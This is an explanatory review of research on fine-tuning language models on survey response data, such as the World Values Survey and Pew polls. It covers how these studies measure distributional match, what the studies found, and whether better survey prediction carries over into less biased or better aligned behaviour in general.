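# Does fine-tuning a language model on survey data make it less biased or better aligned in general?

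## Surveys, fine-tuning and the meanings of "biased" and "aligned"

Survey fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on survey questions paired with human answers or ratings. It is usually meant to teach the model to predict, from a question and the name of a population, the share of people who choose each answer. The training partly achieves this. Whether it also makes a model less biased or better aligned in advice, writing, classification or decisions is a separate question. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers from 46 countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, and wrote that a general benefit "cannot be claimed only based on our study". Most of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so conclusions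 about the largest commercial assistants are partly extrapolation.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict how Nigerians answer the World Values Survey (WVS), a cross-national survey of values and attitudes, and the predictions become fairly accurate. A woman in Lagos then uses the same model as a chatbot. Her parents want her to turn down a job abroad and stay near them, and she asks what she should do. She wants a few paragraphs of advice, but the survey training only rewarded the model for predicting what percentage of respondents choose each lettered option. The advice might now give more weight to duties towards parents, or it might be the same as before. If it did change, she might find it more fitting, or she might disagree with it because it reflects the opinion of an average Nigerian. Researchers use the term *transfer* for a change in behaviour on tasks that differ in form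 from the training data. Whether the survey training gives her better advice depends on whether any transfer happens and whether it is an improvement.

### What a model outputs and what training changes

A language model takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To produce a reply, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Survey work often needs only a single step of this. The researcher writes out the question with its lettered options, ends the prompt where the letter should go, and reads off the model's raw scores for A, B, C and so on. If $z_i$ is the score for option $o_i$, the model's share for that option is

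$$P_{\text{model}}(o_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which makes the shares positive and forces them to add up to one.

The human counterpart is a *response distribution*, the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question. When interviewers in Andorra asked people how interested they were in politics, 15.2% said very interested, 29.0% somewhat, 28.3% not very and 27.5% not at all. *Distributional match* is how close the model's shares are to the human ones. A model that puts 95% on "somewhat interested" matches Andorra poorly, even though that was the most common answer there, because only 29.0% of people chose it.

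Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. In survey fine-tuning the quantity to push down is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$\sum_i P_{\text{human}}(o_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i)}.$$

This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* because this pushes the model to cover the whole range of opinion in a group, including common answers that aren't the most common one.

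Both teams kept the original weights fixed and trained a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights. For a large matrix $W$ in the model, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million fixed ones in the original matrix. Despite its small size, the adapter can change the model's behavior outside the training task, because it acts on every text the model processes, including the message from Lagos, unless someone switches it off.

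The model that the training starts from also matters. A *base model* has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow requests, usually on sample replies and people's ratings of replies. A base model that receives the Lagos message may simply continue it as if it were a letter. On survey questions, instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, tend to put most of their probability on one option.

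### Why surveys

The seventh wave of the WVS, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is the most used source in this work. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, while Cao and colleagues report over 80,000 in 66 countries. The difference probably comes from successive releases of the data. The survey covers topics including family, religion, morality, corruption and government. The other main cross-national source, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey, focuses more on current affairs, with questions on politics, media, technology, religion and ethnicity.

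Researchers turned to surveys because some questions, such as whether employers should prefer natives to immigrants when jobs are scarce, have no correct answer to score a model against. They can instead compare the model's answers with those of the thousands of people who have already responded. Experts choose the topics and test the wording, and the multiple-choice format fits the single-token method above. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) adds that natural speech or everyday decisions might be better evidence of what people value, but such data do not yet offer comparable coverage of many countries or demographic details for each respondent. Suh and colleagues also consider survey data useful for training because they link a stated group to a stated opinion, which ordinary web text rarely does, and because pollsters weight their samples to correct for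 the people they failed to reach.

Nobody designed these questionnaires for language models. *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that insights from using them on models can be brittle, because systematic biases in how models respond to survey prompts confound the comparison with people.

### Whose answers the models resemble

Two studies from 2023 set the agenda. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score for a set of questions $Q$ is

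$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(q)}{N_q-1}\right),$$

where $WD$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other, and $N_q$ is the number of options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. For most models the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

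The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Nearly all the models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. One of the feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates his support even among Democrats.

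In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same across countries, using 353 WVS questions, 2,203 Pew questions and one of Anthropic's models. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak the language. Durmus and colleagues called the populations that the model favoured *WEIRD*, an older social science term that stands for Western, educated, industrialised,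 rich and democratic.

These are old models, but newer measurements find a similar lean in current ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models' answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. Among countries, the models matched Sweden best and Bulgaria worst. Those two countries' scores were 0.09 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, a larger gap than between any two social groups in the study. The models' overall scores range from 0.58 to 0.75, but they are based on average distance, which favors models that answer near the middle of the answer scale. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model, are the two that tend to answer at the midpoint.

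Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked how much of this is signal rather than noise. They placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Two of their twelve models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the self-expressive half. But for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, the variation from random sampling and from rewording the prompt exceeded the variation between models. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 map units, which is as large as the distance between some countries. The evidence for a Western lean therefore looks solid, but the exact position of any one model looks unreliable. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also found a Western lean,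 with models that answer as a "typical person" falling in the map's Catholic European zone.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on the case of the woman in Lagos. It put 101 WVS questions to four large models without any fine-tuning and varied only how the prompt mentioned the country. The user either said "I am from" the country, told the model to answer as a person from there (a *persona prompt*), or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The paper measured how far each prompt moved the answer towards the country's response distribution, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. For GPT-5.4, the gain was 0.073 with the prediction prompt and 0.007 with the user's own statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed the same ordering, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two prompts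 had equally little effect. Nigeria was not among the thirteen countries, and all the answers were multiple-choice, so the test differs from a request for family advice. Still, it shows that a model can predict a country's answers passably and make almost no use of that ability when a user mentions where she is from. It doesn't settle whether the model should use it, since many users would not want their nationality to decide what they hear.

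### What "less biased" can mean

The word covers at least four things in this literature, and studies do not always say which they have measured.

"Less biased" often means only that a model's answers are closer to a population's average answer. The lean towards WEIRD countries is a bias in this sense, and survey fine-tuning directly targets it.

A model can match a survey's overall results while misrepresenting the groups within it. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) describe three imaginary models whose pooled answers match a survey perfectly. One gives every social group the same answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third produces the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong groups. *Faithfulness to differences between and within groups* therefore has to be measured separately, and da Silva and colleagues use three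 measures: how close each group's simulated answers are to its real ones, whether the groups differ from one another as much as they do in the survey, and whether the same pairs of groups are near or far apart. Their fidelity score is the geometric mean of the three, so that a model cannot make up for failing at one by doing well at the others. Simulated answers can also vary too little. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tracks dispersion retention (the standard deviation of a model's simulated answers divided by that of the human answers) and finds it far lower for some non-WEIRD countries.

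Outside survey research, "bias" more commonly means stereotypes and unequal treatment, such as when a model describes a group in clichés or rates the same job application lower under a different name. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) distinguishes this from bias on matters of opinion. The distinction matters because a better match to a survey can make stereotyping worse. One item in Durmus and colleagues' collection is the statement that men make better business executives than women. A model that matches a population in which many people agree has learned to reproduce the prejudice. Prompting a model for a country's view can also exaggerate that view. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how someone from Russia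 would respond, citing Orthodox morality and traditional family values. Across the whole set of questions, however, the same kind of prompt moved its answers closer to Russian ones.

"Biased" can also refer to *political slant in open-ended text*, such as the essays, summaries and conversations people use these systems for. Santurkar and colleagues said they did not know whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would carry over to dialogue. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* cites later work in which multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same models give different results, and in which reordering the options changes the answers. A drop in slant on survey items is therefore weak evidence that the model's essays are less slanted.

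### What "better aligned" can mean

"Alignment" is just as ambiguous. Santurkar and colleagues use it to mean *distributional match*, or how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of whichever group supplies the survey answers, and they call this one aspect of alignment. They note that a higher score might be undesirable, for example if it means matching racist views. A model also can't match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. Whether such a match should count as alignment at all is a normative dispute.

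A more demanding sense of "aligned" is *behaviour that follows the intended values*. A model is aligned in this sense if its judgements and choices fit the values someone has decided it should act on. A model could assign exactly the right probability to "family is very important in my life" and still tell the woman in Lagos to take the job without mentioning her parents. If the developer meant it to give family ties the weight that Nigerians give them, it would be aligned in the first sense but not in this one.

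Developers of commercial assistants mostly mean something else again: a model that is *helpful, honest and harmless*. It answers the question, does not state falsehoods even popular ones, and refuses to assist with serious harm. The model that Durmus and colleagues examined had been through training for exactly these qualities, partly on human feedback and partly on a written set of principles, and its opinions still sat closest to those of a handful of mostly Western countries. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, models with this sort of training often matched the public worse than base models did. Against Americans with incomes below $30,000, the base model davinci scored 0.80 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.69. (The vendors published too little about their models to treat this as a clean before-and-after comparison.)

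Fine-tuning can improve a model in one of these senses but not in another, even within one experiment. da Silva and colleagues trained six open-weight models, of roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters, on Mexican answers to the WVS. They then tested the models on four *held-out questions* (questions kept out of training) about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. For Mexico, the models' average answers moved closer to the survey's by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for how well they reproduced differences among Mexicans fell by 0.010. Because that drop is small and there were only four questions, the cautious reading is that the models matched the average better but did not match the differences between groups any better.

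## What survey fine-tuning achieves at predicting survey answers

Survey fine-tuning makes models better at predicting survey answers, even for countries, groups and questions that the training data left out. The apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison, and much of the improvement is largely unrelated to the population named in the prompt. The study by Cao and colleagues shows both, and it is the starting point for asking whether survey fine-tuning has a general benefit.

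### One example, step by step

Every prompt follows the same template. The one for Andorra asks how someone from there would answer the question about interest in politics, lists the four options as (A) to (D), and ends with the unfinished sentence "my answer would be (". The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over the four letters and the distribution of Andorran answers.

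Suppose the model gives the four options 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The Andorran shares are 15.16%, 29.02%, 28.31% and 27.51%, so the loss is

$$0.1516\ln\frac{0.1516}{0.60}+0.2902\ln\frac{0.2902}{0.20}+0.2831\ln\frac{0.2831}{0.15}+0.2751\ln\frac{0.2751}{0.05}$$

$$\approx -0.209+0.108+0.180+0.469\approx 0.55 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The last term dominates because the model gave 5% to an answer that more than a quarter of Andorrans chose. The first term is negative. Overrating an option costs the model only through the probability it takes away from the others.

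Training then changes the LoRA adapter to lower this loss. For each option, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is the model's share minus the human share. In this example the slope is 0.45 for A and −0.23 for D, so a training step would push A's score down and D's score up, with smaller upward pushes for B and C. The loss doesn't depend on any text the model might write after the letter. It also doesn't depend on how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all, since the softmax covers only the listed options.

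Cao and colleagues trained on 6,841 country-question pairs. They tuned seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters: two sizes of Vicuna, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and three Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the Kullback–Leibler loss worked better than the three alternatives they tried.

### What the tuned models can predict

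The test data differ from the training data by country, by topic, or by both. The researchers trained on 46 countries and held out eight African countries and eleven with a medium GDP, such as Mexico, Greece and Thailand. Nigeria and Morocco are in both held-out groups. They trained on 150 questions about matters such as trust, corruption and migration, used 35 on religion and ethics for validation, and tested on questions about political participation and political systems. The Andorran item above belongs to this last set. Splitting by topic is a harder test than splitting at random, because a random split would leave near-duplicates of many test questions in the training data.

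Their main score relies on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average of the two, $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Unlike the training loss, it gives the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it stays finite when the model gives an option no probability at all. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues report 1−JSD, so that a higher score is better and 1 is a perfect match. These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the average for shuffled options worked out from the five rows above it:

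| Test set | Before tuning | After tuning | Tuned, wrong country in prompt | Tuned, answer options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.753 |
| African countries, trained questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 | 0.820 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Medium-GDP countries, trained questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
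| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.782 |

The tuned model's score drops only a little for countries it never trained on. On questions from the training set, it scores 0.88 to 0.89 for these countries. Nigeria is one of those where it does best, and for close to 80% of these questions the model's top option is also the most common Nigerian answer. The model scores lower on new questions, near 0.78, whether or not the country is new.

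In Cao and colleagues' results, the Llama and Vicuna models do clearly worse on new questions than on trained ones, but the three Qwen models score almost the same on both, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe this difficulty with new questions as general.

Tuning also improves predictions on a different questionnaire, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. It raises Llama's score from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP ones. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna gains less, rising from 0.690 to 0.725 and from 0.668 to 0.709 for the same two groups. Tuning on the official Chinese version of the WVS works about as well as tuning on the English one.

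### How much depends on naming the right country

These gains could come from learning how Peruvians differ from Thais, or from learning how people everywhere tend to spread their answers over a survey scale. To separate the two, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with another picked at random and scored the prediction against the original country's answers.

Fine-tuning raises the Llama model's score from 0.613 to 0.823 when the prompt names the right country. With the wrong country in the prompt, the tuned model still scores 0.786, so about four fifths of the gain (0.173 of 0.210) does not depend on naming the right country. That share is just under half for the base version of the same Llama and about nine tenths for the smallest Qwen.

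Cao and colleagues read the control differently, concluding that tuning made the models more sensitive to the country and did more than teach them the typical spread of answers. Their results support this, but the effect is small. In all seven models, the gap in score between the right and wrong country is wider after tuning, and on average it grows from about 0.005 to about 0.026. The paper's text puts the average drop at 16.7% for tuned models, but its results table shows drops of 0.015 to 0.037, or roughly 2% to 4.5% of the score. So tuning added some knowledge of countries, but for most of the models it added more knowledge of surveys in general than of countries.

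The instruction-tuned Llama improves so much largely because it starts with such a low score. Such models typically concentrate their probability on one answer letter, which greatly lowers a distributional score. The base version scores 0.765 without any survey training, so nearly three quarters of the instruction-tuned model's gain just brings it up to the base model's level. The instruction-tuned model also scored 0.738 without survey training when Cao and colleagues told it to write out the percentages as text. It evidently already held much of the relevant information, but its letter probabilities didn't reflect it.

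Shuffling the answer options lowers the tuned model's average from 0.823 to 0.782. Cao and colleagues reasonably consider this drop small compared with the effect of tuning, but it is slightly larger than the drop from naming the wrong country. The model must therefore have learned, in part, where on a list people's answers usually fall.

However, countries resemble one another, and if Peruvians and Thais really do give similar answers to a question, even a perfect predictor would lose little by confusing them. Scoring one country's real answers as a prediction of another's would show how much there is to learn about countries, but Cao and colleagues didn't report that figure. One of their baselines, which predicts the average answer of the training countries, should come close to it, but scores only about 0.51 on trained questions. A tuned model with the wrong country in the prompt scores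 about 0.83 on the same questions. It is hard to see how an average over 46 countries could do so much worse, so this baseline is probably best ignored.

They did compare how much predictions vary between countries with how much real answers vary, and every model, tuned or not, varied less than people do. For the instruction-tuned Llama, tuning reduced the variation further. (*The Limits of Simulated Societies* measures a related loss as dispersion retention.)

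### Groups within one country

Suh and colleagues trained on survey answers from groups of Americans instead of countries. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with the distribution of its answers to a question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel, and the 22 groups are defined by traits such as region, income, party and religion. One test uses around 500 Pew questions from other waves of the panel, some on topics missing from the training data, such as guns. Another uses 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

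They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, and reported two reference points that Cao and colleagues lack. Predicting equal shares for every option gives an error of 0.178 on the Pew questions. Comparing the human respondents with resamples of themselves gives 0.031, about as low as a prediction could go given the sample sizes.

| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
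|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled humans | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Before tuning, the smallest model is barely better than equal shares, and tuning closes about 47% of the distance between its starting score and the human floor. The largest model starts well ahead of the others, but after tuning all four have similar scores on the Pew questions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scores 0.308 before tuning, far worse than equal shares, and 0.109 afterwards. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 shows the same pattern.

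Suh and colleagues also trained a version on only the most common answer to each question. Its error on the Pew questions was 0.163, compared with 0.106 for the version trained on the full distribution, so most of the benefit comes from learning how opinions are distributed within a group. More data reduces the error, but slowly: training on a random quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement, and the researchers estimate from the trend that Mistral would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error to 0.07.

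Their check on whether the model uses the group label is more convincing than the wrong-country control, because it also measures how much the real groups differ. For every pair of education levels, they measured the distance between the two groups' real answers, and the distance between the model's predictions for one group and the real answers of the other. The distance between real answers grows as the gap in education widens. The untuned model shows no such pattern. The tuned model largely reproduces it, although its training data included only two of the six education levels.

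Tuning also improves predictions for other groups missing from the training data, closing an average of 43% of the gap to the human floor. The improvement is smallest for people whose race was recorded as "Other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%). The researchers suspect that the "Other" group is too mixed for its opinions to be predicted from those of other groups.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned a model on one survey topic at a time and tested it on all the others. The model's match with human answers improved for every pair of topics except one. The paper suggests that this is because topics overlap, since a question about religion may also touch on politics or gender. The results of Cao and colleagues point to another reason that probably contributes, which is that a model that has learned to spread its probability across answers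 in a humanlike way will do better on almost any survey question.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on data from experiments rather than opinion polls. In these experiments, researchers show different texts to different groups of participants and compare their answers. The dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. The model learns to predict one participant's answer from their demographic details, the text they read and the question. Combining the predictions for many people gives a distribution of answers.

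The researchers trained the models on 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40. Tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.205 to 0.151 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and from 0.219 to 0.153 for Llama 3 8B. Uniform guessing scores 0.203, so neither model did better than guessing before it was tuned. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.174 without tuning, and resampled humans score 0.125. Asking the untuned Qwen model to reason before it answered lowered its distance to 0.166, which is about 70% of the improvement from tuning.

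Fine-tuning improved the predicted distributions but made predictions for individuals less accurate. The Qwen model's accuracy, a score based on how far each prediction is from the person's actual answer, fell from 72.9 to 69.5. Matching the distribution and predicting individuals are conflicting goals. If a third of people answer 3, a third 4 and a third 5, a model that always predicts 4 is off by 0.67 on average. A model that draws its answers at random from the true distribution matches that distribution but is off by 0.89 on average. Kolluri and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. The favoured response was a participant's real answer, and the other was a different answer from someone with another demographic profile. This produced the best individual accuracy, 74.0, but a worse match to the distribution,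 0.181.

The model does much better when it has already trained on part of an experiment. When a quarter of the conditions (the texts or situations that participants might get) were held out, Llama's distance on them fell from 0.219 to 0.063, below the 0.090 for resampled humans. That version of Llama had also trained on another model's explanations of the answers. When a quarter of the questions were held out instead, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.114. New questions were harder to predict than familiar questions in a new setting, as in the WVS results for Llama.

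Kolluri and colleagues also report that tuning reduced "bias" by 10.6%, by which they mean the gap in prediction error between the demographic groups that the model predicts best and worst. A smaller gap is desirable in a simulator, but it doesn't measure whether the model would describe those groups in stereotypes or treat them differently.

### Training on a small pilot sample

These datasets are large, but Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested what a researcher can do with a small pilot sample. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the answers of 74 respondents and used it to predict how the other 1,392 rated the same claims.

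They summarised each person by a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones, and compared the predicted scores with the real ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model writes out its answer, gave a distance of 0.63 between the predicted and real distributions. That was worse than putting data from five pilot respondents into the prompt, which gave 0.23. The best result, 0.17, came from fine-tuning the model with a small added classifier, so that it picks an answer category directly instead of writing text. The uncertainty intervals for 0.17 and 0.23 overlap slightly, and each tuned version was trained only once.

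Even the best version predicted individuals weakly. Its discernment scores correlated at 0.37 with the real ones, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. It also did less well for some groups. The researchers compared how discernment was related to age, education, trust in intuition and other traits among simulated and real people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two matched at 0.85 overall and 0.40 for the 215 conservatives. The interval for conservatives runs from 0 to 0.65, so the size of the shortfall is very uncertain.

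### Whether anyone tested something else

All four of these main studies test the model only on predicting human responses. The tests vary the country, the group, the topic, the survey and the experiment, and some of these changes make prediction difficult. But a held-out survey question still has the same form as the training data, so success on it is not transfer to a different kind of task. Kolluri and colleagues write that they did not test open-ended questions or people outside the United States.

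Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSurvey*, tested models on more than multiple-choice questions. The benchmark's four tasks are guessing an interviewee's demographic traits from a conversation, continuing an interview as the respondent, predicting a person's attitude and the reasons for it, and answering questionnaires. They tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on 411,174 survey records and 44,021 interview dialogues from many sources, then on the benchmark's own tasks. Other language models graded the simulated interviews. The Qwen model's naturalness score rose from 3.39 to 3.98 and its consistency score from 2.79 to 3.01, while the Mistral model's naturalness score fell from 3.21 to 2.61. The models produced free text only in the role of a survey respondent, and they were trained on interviews to do so.

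When Lin and colleagues skipped the second stage, the results were much less encouraging than those of the earlier studies. On a questionnaire they had designed, the Qwen model's Wasserstein distance was 1.85 with no tuning, 2.00 after the general first stage and 0.054 after both. For the other two models, the first stage also left the distance almost unchanged, although it raised the share of correct individual answers. Training on hundreds of thousands of records from other surveys therefore did little to improve the predicted distribution on a new one. It isn't clear why this differs so much from the results of Suh and colleagues. Lin and colleagues trained on individual answers instead of distributions, but this may not be the reason, because Kolluri and colleagues did the same and their models improved on unseen experiments.

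*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains models to fill in whole questionnaires so that a simulated person's answers fit together. It tests them on unseen attitudes, unseen countries and both at once. It also includes a task about pricing and stocking products, which uses 488 records from a consumer survey and is separate from the transfer benchmark, though it seems closer to a practical decision.

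Only *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* directly examines ordinary free text. The researchers asked the model free-form questions before and after survey tuning and saw "no discernible difference". They consider this natural because they trained the model only to choose a letter, but that training could still affect free text, since the adapter stays active. The evidence is weak because they compared the answers by reading them, and a reader could easily miss a modest shift in emphasis.

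Cao and colleagues did not test whether survey fine-tuning has a general benefit, and they leave that question to future work. They describe their models as "highly specialized" and fit only for predicting how a given population answers a given question.

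## Three views of what better survey prediction shows

Researchers who agree that survey fine-tuning improves survey prediction still disagree about what else it does. What might be called the *transfer view* holds that survey answers express values, so a model that learns new answers will also give different advice and judgments. The *agnostic view* holds that better survey scores are no reason to expect any change outside surveys until someone tests for it. The *damage view* holds that the training can make a model worse by making it represent people as more alike than they are, impairing its knowledge or weakening its safety. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, and some results support more than one.

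### Survey answers as expressions of values

The transfer view starts from the idea that people's survey answers help predict how they act. For example, someone who tells an interviewer that making her parents proud is one of her main goals will probably consult them before she moves abroad. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) chose the WVS for this reason in *CultureLLM*, an early attempt to make models culturally aware by training them on the survey. They cite attitude–behaviour consistency, a theory from social psychology that they say "emphasizes that people's opinion is consistent with their behaviors".

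The next premise is that a model also has something like values that it uses across many tasks. Li and colleagues write that "models can learn the basic values from the opinions" to explain why training on English survey questions could help with tasks in other languages. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) offers some evidence for this premise. It used a simple linear classifier to predict which of two language models had the better safety score, based on their measured values. With the most predictive of four value systems, the classifier was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) add that a model's values seem to be connected. When they trained models on replies that express one value, such as empathy, the models' writing also expressed related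 values more often, and sometimes contrasting ones.

The last premise is that training on survey answers changes whatever produces the answers, not only the answers themselves. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* by training models on ratings of value statements. They checked whether this could "induce shifts that appear not only on held-out survey questions" but also in more lifelike situations. They found some transfer to judgements about everyday conflicts, which they called "strongly model- and value-dependent".

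Neither team claims that survey training makes a model better aligned in general, though that hope is behind this research. Li and colleagues say their work is mainly about "value understanding" but could be extended to alignment. Nie and colleagues warn against relying on survey fine-tuning as "a standalone safety or alignment mechanism".

The premise that people's attitudes predict their behaviour is weaker than it looks. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that people often behave differently from the attitudes they report. They appear to cite the same 1981 chapter, by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna, that Li and colleagues cite for the opposite point. The chapter's main conclusion is that attitudes predict behaviour better when they come from direct experience, which doesn't support a general rule in either direction. It also concerns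 people, whose answers and actions come from the same life, so it doesn't show whether a model's survey answers and its advice have a common source.

The 86% figure doesn't establish that changing only a model's stated values would change which requests it refuses, because the figure comes from comparing finished models with one another. A developer who works hard on safety probably changes both the stated values and the refusals, so the two will go together across models.

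There is also evidence that models with no survey training do not always act on the values they state. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes models that state socially desirable values but do not follow them in the advice they write. *Value FULCRA* (2023) calls self-report questionnaires unreliable for language models because the answers depend on how the prompt is worded, and it looks for values in the models' behaviour instead. Arora and colleagues object that the questionnaires "presume agency and coherence" that a model may not have.

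### Why survey scores cannot settle the matter

Cao and colleagues do not argue at length for their caution about wider effects, but their method gives a reason for it. The training loss depends on the model's weights only through the option probabilities that follow a survey prompt. So two models with the same option probabilities on the training prompts have the same loss, whatever they write in response to other prompts.

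Suppose two models finish training with identical losses. One has learned to spread probability across the answers the way people in a country tend to answer, but only when a prompt names the country, lists lettered options and ends with an open bracket. On all other text it behaves as it did before. The other model's general dispositions have changed, so it now gives more weight to family and religion in everything it writes. The two models would give the woman in Lagos quite different advice, but a developer who looks only at the loss can't tell them apart.

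A rough count shows why one can't assume that the survey data determine the model. A question with $n$ options fixes $n-1$ numbers, so even if every question had ten options, Cao and colleagues' 6,841 training pairs would fix at most 61,569 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for just one large matrix has roughly 65,000 trainable numbers, and developers usually adapt many matrices at once. The count doesn't prove that the different solutions would give different advice.

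Held-out survey questions do rule something out, namely that the model has merely memorised the training answers. They don't separate the survey rule from the general change, because a new question arrives in the same template and the rule applies to it just as well. The same is true of new countries, and of the Pew questions, which Cao and colleagues put into a similar format. One can express this with Bayes' rule, where $E$ is a high score on held-out survey questions:

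$$\frac{P(\text{general change}\mid E)}{P(\text{survey rule}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{general change})}{P(E\mid \text{survey rule})}\times\frac{P(\text{general change})}{P(\text{survey rule})}.$$

If a high score is about equally likely under both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the test barely changes the odds. The wrong-country control arguably shifts the odds towards the survey rule, because a model can achieve the gains that remain under that control by learning how people use answer scales, without changing its values.

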